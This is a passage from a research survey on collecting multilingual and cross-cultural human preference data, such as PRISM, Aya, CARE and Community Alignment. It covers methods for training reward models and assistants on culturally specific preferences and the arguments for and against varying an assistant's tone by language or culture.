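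Of the three main studies, only the Japanese experiment collected native speakers' opinions on tone, and it tested a translator rather than an assistant. Anthropic's study covers an assistant's real answers, and much of it concerns tone, but a model judged them. TaarofBench has the clearest standard of what native speakers expect, but it covers a ritual in which an assistant seldom takes part. Learning what Persian or Hindi speakers think of an assistant's tone when it answers their own questions would require asking them, in their own language, about answers written in that language.

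## Collecting preferences in many languages and cultures

Several projects have collected judgements from more countries or languages than the annotator pools behind the first assistants, but none focused on tone. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), people born in 75 countries talked with chatbots in English and rated the answers. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes requests and answers that volunteers wrote in 65 languages for Aya, a project led by Cohere's research lab. For *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rated answers to questions about culture. HelpSteer3-Preference, also from 2025, is a general-purpose collection. Anugraha and colleagues report that a reward model built on it used about 40,500 examples in 13 languages. The largest of these datasets is Community Alignment,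 which Zhang and colleagues at Meta released in 2025 and revised in February 2026.

| Dataset | People | Languages | Answers they saw | What they had to do | Nearest evidence on tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants | English | Up to four, from different models | Rate each from "terrible" to "perfect" | Comments on style |
| Aya | 2,997 registered volunteers | 65 | None to choose between | Write and edit requests and answers | How speakers phrase answers |
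| HelpSteer3-Preference | Human annotators | 13 | Pairs | Judge general quality, such as helpfulness | Choices that also depend on content |
| CARE | Nine main annotators | Chinese, Arabic, Japanese | One from each of nine models | Rate cultural appropriateness from 1 to 10 | Questions about social norms |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators | English, French, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese | Four, mostly written to differ | Pick a personal favourite | Written reasons for choices |

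### How the choice of participants changes the winner

Kirk and colleagues recruited participants in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Two samples roughly matched the British and American censuses by age, gender and ethnicity, and people from other countries joined through 33 separate national studies. Before talking to a chatbot, participants described their background and values and said how they wanted an assistant to behave. The dataset links every rating to the participant's profile, so it contains much of the hidden context that ordinary reward models lack.

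Participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings of how important it is for an assistant to share their values averaged 54 and varied far more. These general ratings correlated only weakly with how participants later rated the same qualities in real answers. Asking people about tone in a questionnaire might therefore be a poor substitute for showing them answers in different tones.

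In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and participants rated the answers with a slider. The models' rankings varied with who was rating. Llama-7b fell seven places among participants in Asia, Mistral-7b rose seven in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Some of this movement may be chance, since even random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings. The models also differed in knowledge, refusals and much else, so Llama-7b's lower rank in Asia can't show that people there disliked its tone.

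The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew between 10 and 100 people from the American sample, found each group's favourite model and measured how well it suited the rest. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly, and all-male groups tended to make worse choices for everyone else. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to make better choices for the population on average than representative groups of 100, but those choices left non-white Americans worse off.

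Even the most popular model left many people unsatisfied. Americans would choose its answer over those of three other models about 45% of the time, compared with 25% if they had no preference.

PRISM has some direct evidence on how an answer's manner affects its score. Answers that ended with a question, such as an offer to say more, scored higher. Disclaimers that an AI has no personal opinions lowered the score, and outright refusals lowered it further. Together with other features of layout and length, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores, and Kirk and colleagues report the effects for all participants together, not by country. They told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway people. That limit leaves room for softened criticism but not for the long, effusive replies that users may find most foreign.

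### What the projects asked people to do

PRISM didn't tell participants what counts as a good answer, and Community Alignment instructed people to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. This makes both datasets better evidence of personal taste than InstructGPT's data.

The annotators for CARE had the narrower task of ranking nine models' answers from most to least culturally appropriate and scoring each one. Guo and colleagues had two main annotators for Chinese, two for Arabic and five for Japanese, and checked their ratings against those of nine more people. Agreement was very high, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92, far above the agreement on how polite Wikipedia comments are.

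The subject matter explains much of this. Guo and colleagues left out highly controversial topics, and many of the remaining questions have a right answer, which even native speakers often had to look up. Arabic speakers immediately knew the answer to only 20% of the questions about language, proverbs and slang. Ratings of answers to such questions mostly measure cultural knowledge. The questions about social norms come closer to measuring tone, but an assistant that correctly explains how to greet a teacher may still address the user in the wrong manner.

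Researchers have not settled on what counts as a cultural question. Guo and colleagues took many of their questions from Aya, keeping 1,324 of its 4,909 Chinese items, 600 of its 3,264 Japanese items and 457 of its 14,210 Arabic items, or 11% of the three sets combined. Sahu and colleagues had used a tagging model and found cultural content in 68% of Aya. The two teams examined different mixes of languages, but much of the gap must come from what they counted as cultural.

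Aya contains no comparisons, but its volunteers' edits resemble them. About 65,000 of its 204,114 entries are edited versions of existing text, including machine translations and other volunteers' work. A developer who had both versions could treat each edit as a preference for the new text over the old. However, the edits followed shared rules, including one to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Edited answers were 25% longer on average. Halfway through the project, Singh and colleagues added a quality score to the public leaderboard to encourage careful work and longer answers, and answers then became noticeably longer.

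If Japanese speakers consider a one-line answer courteous and efficient, a rule applied to all 65 languages would have removed evidence of that preference. Some differences in length remained, however. Japanese answers were on average 31% shorter than the requests, while Yoruba answers were many times longer.

These contrasts might come from a few individuals, because the median language had only 15 contributors. In 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote all the entries. One volunteer wrote all the Sindhi entries and another wrote all the Zulu ones, so an assistant that learned Zulu manners from Aya would learn them from one person.

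### When every answer starts the same way

However well a project chooses its annotators, they can pick only from the answers it shows them. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing what people choose with what models write. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey by factor analysis, a method that finds which answers tend to go together:

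- Traditional versus secular-rational values. The traditional end stresses religion, family ties, national pride and deference to authority, and the secular-rational end stresses reason and individual choice.
- Survival versus self-expression values. The survival end stresses economic and physical security and goes with low trust in others. The self-expression end stresses autonomy, tolerance, environmental protection and a say in decisions.

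Both dimensions concern values, not tone.

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States, in samples representative by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as one for help talking to their mother, and chose among four answers. On most requests, two answers leaned towards opposite ends of an Inglehart-Welzel dimension, a third was balanced, and the fourth was Llama 3.3's default reply. The researchers scored the two leaning answers 0 and 1 and the balanced one 0.5, then averaged the scores of each person's choices.

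In every country, scores clustered around the balanced point, with many people on each side. The countries looked much alike. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate nations well on questions about God or abortion, but did not on these everyday requests.

Some of the spread within countries must be noise, because each person's score is based on few choices. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two dimensions, each person made about seven choices per dimension, before the researchers removed choices of the default reply. With seven choices, the scores of people choosing entirely at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale. The models' scores are less noisy because they average over all the prompts, so the contrast between varied people and uniform models is probably somewhat exaggerated.

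Zhang and colleagues had 21 models answer the same prompts 20 times each, and used GPT-4o to compare every answer with the balanced one. Noise does not explain where the models' scores fell. In English, almost all the scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. They leaned less strongly that way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

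According to the paper, the models' English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. This is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. It doesn't measure how often people would choose a model's answer.

Models' answers can be uniform in tone too. GPT-4o wrote four answers to the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", and all four began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

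Preference data can hide disagreement between groups when the answers being compared are similar. Suppose that going from the plainest possible answer to the warmest adds 1 to the reward for group A and subtracts 1 for group B. If annotators compare those two extremes, 73% of group A and 27% of group B choose the warm answer, and fewer than 20 people per group are enough to detect the difference with 80% reliability. If the answers differ in warmth by only a twentieth of that range, the groups' tastes are just as opposed, but the shares are 51.2% and 48.8%, close to chance, and detecting the difference takes about 6,300 choices per group.

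### Writing answers to differ on purpose

Developers usually obtain candidate answers by running a model several times independently. On average across the survey's prompts, only 15% of sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, the probability that a set of four contains at least one is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. Reaching 60% would take 23 answers per set, too many for an annotator to read. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

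Zhang and colleagues instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked one model to write four answers at once and told it that the answers should represent diverse values. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values rose from 30% to 53%, although they did not mention either in the prompt. Assistants also learned different values much more effectively from sets that a single model generated this way than from independent answers from 21 models.

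With the new method, GPT-4o's answers to the procrastinating user varied more. One answer was that the user might need a break or some company, another was a proposal to talk through the task, and a third was a question about whether the user had considered spending just five minutes on it. These answers differ in tone as well as values, since the one encouraging work is also less indulgent. A person who chose it might want more discipline or just a less effusive tone. To study tone alone, researchers would need answers that give the same advice in different tones.

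### Four answers that differ only in tone

Suppose a student asks an assistant whether an essay is ready to submit. The essay is 400 words over the limit, and its third section has no sources. The following invented answers vary directness and warmth separately.

| | Plainer | Warmer |
|---|---|---|
| More direct | "I have checked the whole essay against the rules you sent. Don't submit it yet. It's 400 words over the limit, and section three has no sources." | "I know how much work goes into an essay like this. Don't submit it yet. It's 400 words over the limit, and section three has no sources." |
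| Less direct | "I have checked the whole essay against the rules you sent. Could you hold off on submitting it? It's 400 words over the limit, and section three has no sources." | "I know how much work goes into an essay like this. Could you hold off on submitting it? It's 400 words over the limit, and section three has no sources." |

All four answers give the same advice for the same reasons. The plainer and warmer versions have opening sentences of equal length, so a preference for longer answers can't be mistaken for a preference for warmth.

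A choice among these four answers shows annotators' preferences on both features. Suppose 41% chose the warm, less direct answer, 29% the warm, direct one, 17% the plain, less direct one and 13% the plain, direct one. Then 70% chose a warm answer and 58% chose a less direct one, which correspond to reward gaps of about 0.85 and 0.32. Other patterns would show that the features interact, for example if people liked warmth only when the verdict was direct.

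A model could produce such sets if researchers asked for diverse tones instead of diverse values and told it to keep the facts the same. Someone would have to check the results, because a model can soften the verdict along with the wording. Researchers also can't learn how much warmth people want from four strongly contrasting responses. The values survey included a balanced answer for people who preferred neither extreme, and a test of tone would need one too.

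The design doesn't transfer automatically to other languages. In Korean, the writer must also choose a speech level. Offering two levels would double the set from four answers to eight, so researchers might have to vary speech level on some prompts and directness or warmth on others.

### Choices in five languages

Community Alignment applies negatively correlated sampling to values. Annotators opened some conversations with prewritten prompts and others with their own. In the first round, they chose among one default answer and three answers that Llama 3.3 had written to differ. They then continued each conversation for one to three more rounds, choosing among four deliberately varied answers each time.

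The dataset contains 233,319 such choices. About 154,000 of them (66%) are in French, Hindi, Italian or Portuguese, more than twice the non-English total in the Chatbot Arena release. Zhang and colleagues also describe it at one point as the first multilingual open preference dataset, which is harder to defend. They mention OpenAssistant, an earlier collection mostly in English and Spanish, and Guo and colleagues cite both it and HelpSteer3-Preference as native multilingual data. However, HelpSteer3-Preference seems to have little data in some languages, since Guo and colleagues used only about 1,100 Chinese pairs and 200 Japanese pairs from it.

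Community Alignment could help researchers study tone. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree. The median annotator made 67 choices, which may be enough to distinguish a consistent preference for brisk answers from a passing mood. Annotators also explained their reasons for 44% of choices. One praised an answer about a child's development for its "measured advice".

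The choices could also show which form of "you" speakers of French, Hindi, Italian and Portuguese want from an assistant, but only where the answers they compared used different forms. The request to Llama for diverse values didn't include varying the form of "you". Counting the forms in the published answers would show how many comparisons in the dataset can be used for this purpose.

The researchers had Llama draft the prewritten prompts and told it to avoid sensitive subjects, including mental, emotional and physical health. This omission matters more for tone than for values, because bad news about an illness and requests for comfort are among the situations in which bluntness or warmth matters most to a user. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but then usually only one person would have judged the answers.

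### Translated and native text

Researchers who want to compare countries have to decide whether people in each should judge the same text. In the five-country survey, professional translators put the prompts and answers into each language and dropped a few prompts that didn't make sense abroad, such as one about the SAT, an American university entrance test. Because everyone chose between answers with much the same content, differences between countries are unlikely to come from different material.

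Asking participants to compare translated answers works better for studying their values than their preferences about tone. If a translator uses *vous* in every French answer, for example, participants can't choose one that uses *tu*.

Native writing avoids this problem but makes comparison harder. In Community Alignment, an annotator in Lyon and another in Jaipur wrote their own prompts and saw different answers. If the French annotator chose shorter answers, the cause could be French taste, the subject of the conversation or the way Llama writes French. The dataset also includes 1,146 prepared prompts, which reduce the differences in subject. However, professionals translated these from English, and a model generated the originals to resemble requests from an English speaker.

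Even when speakers write their own prompts, the answers they judge usually come from a model trained largely on English text. A Hindi speaker choosing among four Hindi answers from Llama may find that they all sound foreign and pick the one that sounds least so. CARE partly avoids this by including some answers written by people, and Aya's 138,844 original entries were all written by people. A dataset designed for tone could combine the two approaches. Researchers would set the facts each answer must contain, and native speakers would write a version for each of the four combinations of directness and warmth. Other speakers would then confirm that the "warm" versions sounded warm before annotators chose among them.

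### Annotators who can work in English

Recruiting annotators in more countries doesn't guarantee that they resemble most people there. PRISM accepted only English speakers, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that its participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Community Alignment's annotators judged answers in their own languages, but they had to read instructions and write their explanations in English so that the company managing them could check their work. A French or Hindi speaker who was uncomfortable with a form of address, for example, had to explain why in English.

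This requirement probably affected who took part. Between 74% and 82% of annotators in each country had completed post-secondary education. The highest figure was for India, where most adults have never attended college. India's annotators were also 69% male, and 74% were under 35. Zhang and colleagues aimed to match people who use generative AI, not the whole population, but they still missed their targets. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 annotators roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country, but could not balance it by education.

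For CARE, native speakers studying abroad wrote 646 new questions about social norms and everyday life after searching social media for phrases such as "culture shock". The Chinese and Arabic annotators were university students, and the Japanese annotators were working graduates who had spent time overseas. People who have lived abroad may notice customs that others take for granted, which makes them good at writing questions. But their questions also favour what surprises people who move abroad, so the questions may exaggerate the contrasts between cultures.

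For tone, the bias could be in the opposite direction. People who study or work in English are more used to its conventions, and may find a cheerful, first-name manner less odd than others in their country do. If so, datasets like these would understate how much countries differ on tone. Researchers could partly test this with Community Alignment by comparing more and less educated annotators within India or Brazil, but the dataset can't represent people who speak no English.

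Projects have a financial incentive to recruit people who are easy to reach and check. PRISM paid £9 an hour for sessions that averaged 70 minutes. The total was about £15,750, or 58 pence for each of its 27,172 rated exchanges, not counting fees or the researchers' time. CARE paid its Chinese and Arabic annotators $18 an hour, and Community Alignment paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. If each choice in Community Alignment took just under four minutes, as each exchange did in PRISM, pay alone would have totaled roughly $420,000 to $1.4 million.

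A study devoted to tone could be much smaller. At the same speed and rates, the 20,000 comparisons needed to test four pools of annotators would cost about $36,000 to $116,000. Recruiting people who speak no English would raise the cost because researchers would need instructions, training and quality checks in each language.

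## Training on culturally specific preferences

The simplest way to train on comparisons from several cultures is to pool them and fit one reward model. The alternatives are to train a separate reward model for each group, a shared model with extra weight on comparisons from small groups, or a shared model that takes a description of the user as input along with the prompt.

### Four ways to use the same comparisons

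In the invented example of the two tax answers, group A supplies 80% of the comparisons and chooses the warmer answer 70% of the time, while group B chooses it 30% of the time. The table uses the same β of 0.1 as the example and the same starting model, which is equally likely to give either answer.

| Design | Warmer answers to group A | Warmer answers to group B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
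| One pooled reward model | 99.3% | 99.3% | The larger group decides for both |
| One reward model per group | 99.98% | 0.02% | Each learns from fewer comparisons |
| Shared model, groups weighted equally | 50% | 50% | Neither group gets the tone it prefers |
| Shared model told the user's group | Up to 99.98% | As low as 0.02% | It may ignore the description |

Separate models look best in this example only because it assumes plenty of data. Suppose group B's preference were weaker, with 45% choosing the warmer answer. A majority would still favor warmth in about 7% of samples of 200 comparisons and 25% of samples of 20. Training on such a sample would amplify the mistake. A separate model also has to learn what both groups agree on, such as that a correct date is better than a wrong one, from group B's few comparisons. Starting from a general reward model reduces this problem.

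Weighting can't satisfy two groups with opposite tastes, because the model gives an answer the same score for every user. It works better when one group has a stronger preference than the other. If group A chose the warmer answer 55% of the time and group B 35%, weighting the groups equally would cut the share of warm answers from about 60% to 12%. That would suit group B and matter little to group A, whose preference for warmth is weak.

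A model that is given the user's group can learn shared preferences from everyone's data and needs group data only to learn how the groups differ. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, PAL, which represents each user as a mixture of a few typical preference profiles. PAL can therefore adapt to a new user from a few of their choices, without a national label.

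In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to gender-related prompts. They then used DPO to tune separate copies of seven models on ratings from different groups, such as liberals and conservatives, with equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models tuned on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.7 points.

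Emotional awareness is close to tone, so this is some evidence that a group's preferences can change an assistant's manner. It is puzzling, though, that models trained on conservative and Black participants' ratings scored lower, since these participants had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did. Stricter ratings may give a model clearer examples of what to avoid. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini, which scored the models, may rate emotional awareness more like liberal and White participants do. The study didn't compare models tuned on American ratings with models tuned on German ratings.

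In pooled training, how developers handle disagreement among raters affects the result. Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity by 0.242 when they kept every rating but by only 0.158 when they took a majority vote. Averaging the ratings for each reply reduced it by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all, so the extra training examples from keeping every rating probably explain little of the difference.

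Telling a model whom it represents doesn't guarantee that its answers will reflect that information. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six open models to imitate World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, rather than using preference training. Each prompt described a person by country, age, education and other traits. The models' answers moved 1.7 to 11.9 points closer to those of real respondents on a 100-point scale. But the average difference between a model's answers for people from different countries, which was 17.5 to 31.2 points before fine-tuning, fell to under 11. Among real respondents, the difference was 37.9 points.

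The scoring method encourages this flattening because it gives partial credit for nearby answers. If respondents spread evenly over five options, a model that always picks the middle one scores 70, while a model that matches the human spread by picking at random scores 60. After fine-tuning, the models' answers were closer to the respondents' on average but differed less between the people they were supposed to represent. The models were trained on answers from only 20 people per country, so more data might preserve more of the differences.

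### Learning from a country's disagreements

Oh and colleagues published their own method, steerable cultural preference optimization (SCPO), in June 2026. It produces a separate reward model for each country but uses a general reward model to choose and weight the training pairs:

1. The general model scores both answers in each pair that people from the country judged. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between the scores into the probability that the general model would make the same choice.
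2. A filter removes pairs for which this probability reaches a threshold, 0.5 in the basic version. The remaining pairs are those where the country's participants and the general model disagree.
3. Each remaining pair gets a weight, W = min(exp((r₊ − r₋)/T), 1). Here r₊ and r₋ are the general model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, and T, which is 1 in the basic version, controls how quickly the weight falls as disagreement grows.
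4. A copy of the general model trains on these pairs, with each pair's contribution to the loss multiplied by W.

For example, a South African participant preferred a poem about family that the general model had scored 0.28 below the alternative, so the pair gets a weight of about 0.76. In another South African pair, about whether rich people control the government, the preferred response had scored 1.4 lower, so the weight is 0.25. The method therefore learns mainly from mild disagreements. Oh and colleagues reason that strong ones are more likely to come from errors or extreme opinions.

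Like Anugraha and colleagues' filter, this precaution against careless annotators could suppress sincere preferences about tone. If the general model strongly favoured effusive replies and nearly everyone in a country disliked them, the comparisons recording that dislike would count least.

Disagreement can also reveal a fault in the general model. A Canadian who asked about learning Japanese late in life preferred an encouraging reply to one written as if by a 58-year-old learner. The general model scored the second reply 6.25 points higher. The method classifies this pair as specific to Canada, although people in most countries would probably have made the same choice. The weighting reduces its influence almost to zero.

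The training data came from PRISM conversations in Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. Oh and colleagues tested the method with a small OpenAssistant reward model and the larger Tülu 3. They measured how often each predicted the choices of participants left out of training.

| Average accuracy over seven countries | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| General model, no further training | 58.6% | 62.6% |
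| Trained on all of a country's pairs | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| SCPO, basic version | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| SCPO, tuned version | 63.4% | 61.8% |

Oh and colleagues report gains of up to 7 points over training on all of a country's pairs. The largest gain was in Mexico, where the basic version raised the OpenAssistant model's accuracy from 60.9% to 67.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 122 pairs, which would make the gain about eight pairs. In four of the other six countries, the basic version did slightly worse than training on all the pairs. The tuned version's advantage was more even and averaged 1.3 points, but Oh and colleagues seem to have chosen its settings using the same test pairs, which would make it look better than it is.

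The claim of up to 280% greater data efficiency also needs qualification. It corresponds to training on roughly a third of the pairs, but with Tülu 3, training on that filtered data did worse than training on all the pairs. With OpenAssistant, the tuned version kept 58% of the pairs and beat training on the full set. It also beat training on the same number of randomly chosen pairs, 63.7% to 60.3%. But the filter can run only after people have judged every pair, so it saves computing time, not annotation.

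Most of these results measure general agreement with a country's participants, which reflects tone along with everything else that affects a choice. Oh and colleagues also compared the reward models' scores with national survey answers in Australia, Canada, Chile and Mexico. Average similarity rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100, but the comparison included only countries where SCPO had already done best on PRISM.

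Oh and colleagues observe that the replies in the pairs their weighting emphasises often differ in tone, style or depth of explanation, but their evidence on tone is a set of examples. In one, a New Zealander who asked about teaching boundaries preferred a reply that opened with sympathy to one that opened with a general remark. However, the general model also assigned a probability of about 92% to the sympathetic reply being preferred, so the filter would have removed that pair.

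The paper acknowledges that its data is entirely in English and that its results may not hold for Spanish in Mexico or Hebrew in Israel. It treats each country as one group, which can hide minorities within the country. It also defines country-specific preferences by their disagreement with a general reward model and warns against reading them as authentic cultural values. Replacing the general model would change which preferences count as Mexican, even if Mexicans' preferences stayed the same.

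### Testing whether reward models understand culture

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark (CARB). It contains 8,576 prompts in ten languages, with each language representing one culture. For each prompt, a reward model must pick the best of four answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

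The prompts cover four areas. The commonsense questions are about local customs and beliefs, and the language questions are about idioms. The values questions come from the World Values Survey, and the safety prompts come from collections of toxic text. The researchers produced correct answers by giving strong language models accurate cultural references, and wrong answers by giving them references that didn't match the question. Annotators checked 200 sets per culture and agreed with one another more than 80% of the time.

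The best system, Qwen3-235B, which judges by writing out an assessment, averaged 76.5%. The best ordinary reward model, which outputs only a score, reached 73.0%. Safety was the easiest area and values the hardest. None of the four areas directly measures tone, since a reward model can identify the right explanation of a Korean idiom without being able to judge how polite the explanation should be.

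Zhang, Chen and colleagues also examined whether reward models relied on surface cues. They took 100 commonsense items each for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and altered the answers in four ways. One alteration changed the central cultural fact, which should affect the score. The other three, which the team thought should matter little, removed the culture's name, changed the answer's language or rephrased the sentence. Only three of the ten reward models in this test responded mainly to the fact, while the scores of the other seven depended more on surface cues.

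The test suits cultural knowledge but could mislead a developer who cares about tone. Rephrasing "you should refuse the gift at first" as an order makes the advice blunter without changing the fact. A reward model that ignored all such changes would look robust on this test but could not choose between polite and blunt answers.

CARB scores were nevertheless good predictors of what assistants learned. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter model with each of 17 reward models, then tested the assistants on cultural questions. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in results, while scores on M-RewardBench, which consists of translated English comparisons, explained less than 10%. This is fairly strong evidence that a reward model's cultural knowledge affects the assistant trained with it. GPT-4o helped build CARB and judged some of the assistants' answers,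 which could inflate the relationship, but the relationship also held for multiple-choice questions with fixed answers.

The same researchers improved a reward model by training it to write down culturally appropriate criteria before judging. Their 7-billion-parameter version's score on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. When they retrained a rival method in a comparable way, its score rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, so the training data may account for more of the improvement than the written criteria do.

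### What training on CARE changed

Guo and colleagues used CARE to train assistants directly, using DPO on the answers that native speakers had rated highest and lowest for each question. GPT-4o then rated, from 1 to 10, how well the assistants' answers to 150 new questions per culture matched reference answers written by people. Its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of native speakers.

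| Model | Chinese, before → after | Arabic, before → after | Japanese, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All 12 scores rose, though some gains were tiny. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training strengthens models that already have knowledge of a culture and does little for those that don't. Mistral's results fit this account, but Llama started only slightly ahead of Mistral in Chinese and made the largest gain in the table.

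The Japanese results better support the idea that a model needs the relevant knowledge before preference training. Further training on Japanese text, followed by Japanese instructions, raised Llama's score from 2.63 to 5.69. Preference training on CARE then added only 0.32. Comparisons can teach a model which of its possible answers to give, but they are an inefficient way to teach it facts.

With the number of training pairs held constant, Llama answered questions about Chinese or Arab culture best after training on a mixture of local and foreign topics. This suggests that, at least for knowledge, sharing data between cultural groups works better than training each model only on questions about one culture.

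Scores on social norms, the results most closely related to tone, also rose in all 12 cases. Llama's score in Arabic, for instance, rose from 2.87 to 3.70. Each score is based on only 30 questions and measures how closely the model's description of a norm matched the reference answer, not whether the model followed that norm with its user.

### Telling the model who is asking

Adding a sentence to the prompt costs far less than building a new dataset. In March 2026, Eren, Michalak and colleagues tested this approach on five open models, using ten survey questions, in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*. They placed the models' answers on a map of Inglehart and Welzel's two value dimensions and measured the average distance to each country's actual position. They also used DSPy, a program that automatically searches for better instructions, and tested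 the prompts it found on countries left out of the search.

| Model | No country named | "You are a citizen of X" | Best automatic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Naming the country reduced the distance by 29% to 56%, and automatic prompts reduced it further for four models. The improvement was largest for countries furthest from the model's default answers. With one automatic prompt, GPT-OSS 120B moved 4.29 units closer to Jordan and only 0.14 closer to the United States. These gains are large for so little effort, but Eren and colleagues measured them with English multiple-choice survey questions and acknowledge that the results may not carry over to open-ended conversation.

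The instruction also asks the model to answer as a citizen of a given country, which is a different task from responding to a user from that country. A model can imitate a Jordanian respondent without changing how it addresses a Jordanian user. In Pourdavood's experiment, the prompt instead named the user's country, and Claude usually took the same position in its advice regardless of the country.

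A cultural instruction can also affect answers where culture is irrelevant. *CoCoA* (2026) reports that prompts giving a model a cultural persona pushed it towards local names and products even when the sentence contained no cultural cue. An assistant with a similar instruction might add Japanese examples to an answer about spreadsheets.

Guo and colleagues compared training and prompting more directly by trying both on the same CARE questions. A role-play prompt improved the untrained model in seven of the 12 combinations of model and language, while DPO improved it in all 12. The prompt alone beat DPO alone in three cases, including Qwen in Chinese (7.94 against 7.61), but it lowered Gemma's Arabic score from 5.33 to 4.07. When the trained and untrained models were both given the prompt, the trained model still did better in nine of the 12 cases. Prompting is therefore a sensible first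 attempt, but it is less dependable than training and doesn't replace it.

The few comparisons more closely related to tone had similar results. In Tenzer and colleagues' experiment, identifying the reader as Japanese slightly improved the emails without any training, but Llama 3 learned far more taarof from DPO than from examples in the prompt.

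## Whether an assistant's tone should differ by language or culture

Developers can make an assistant's tone vary with a user's language or country, at least roughly, by training it on local preferences or describing the user in the prompt. Whether they should is partly a moral question that developers have not settled. Anthropic found that Claude's replies were warmer in Hindi than in Russian. The company writes that Claude's constitution doesn't specify how the values Claude expresses should vary by language, and that it doesn't know which kinds of variation users want.

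### The case for adapting

The argument for adaptation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Respect reaches a listener only through forms that the listener recognises as respectful.
2. Communities differ in which forms they recognise.
3. An assistant with one manner for everybody will therefore seem rude or cold to some communities.

The strongest argument for varying tone by language comes from grammar. A developer who wants an assistant to sound the same in English and French still has to choose between *tu* and *vous*. Endearments also differ in how they are received. A shopkeeper in Cairo may call a customer he has never met *habibi*, but its literal translation, "my beloved", would startle a customer in Leeds. Even a developer who wants the same manner everywhere has to aim for the same effect rather than the same words, which requires knowledge of local norms.

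Beyond grammar, the premises of the argument for varying tone by culture are less secure. Listeners make allowances for foreigners who miss an honorific and may do the same for software. Japanese readers rated plain translations of American emails well above the midpoint for appropriateness. Communities do differ on average, but country usually explains only a few per cent of the variation in what people like. Even if the premises hold, they imply only that a single tone will suit some people badly, not that culture is the best way to identify them, since someone in Leeds may find reassurance just as cloying as someone in Osaka does.

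### The case for one manner

The main argument for using the same tone in every language is that answers should be equally informative whichever language users ask in. If Claude's extra warmth in Hindi makes a weak business plan seem sound, few Hindi speakers will see the blunter answer they would have got in Russian.

The other argument concerns stereotyping. To adapt, an assistant usually has to guess a user's community from a language, a name or a place, and then treat the user like its average member. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) warns that steering a model by broadly defined attributes can obscure differences among people who share them. It suggests that developers may sometimes need to consider several attributes together. Combining attributes makes the groups narrower, but the assistant has to know or guess more about each user.

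An assistant can be equally candid with two readers without wording its replies the same way. The same softened reply can warn one reader and reassure another, as with the café plan, so using one tone for everyone could create the inequality it was meant to prevent. The argument from equality rules out different verdicts in different languages, but it rules out different tones only where they leave readers unequally informed. The objection about stereotyping still stands, because it concerns how the assistant chooses a tone.

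### Four hard cases

Choosing a tone by language works worst when many societies share the language. To a young customer in Madrid, *usted*, the formal Spanish "you", can sound distant, while in parts of Colombia families use it at home. Arabic speakers in Rabat and Riyadh share a written standard but differ in some everyday manners, and people in Lagos, Manila and Leeds all work in English. Using a single tone for Spanish would recreate among Spanish speakers the skew that adapting tone is meant to correct, probably in favour of whichever country supplied the most text or annotators.

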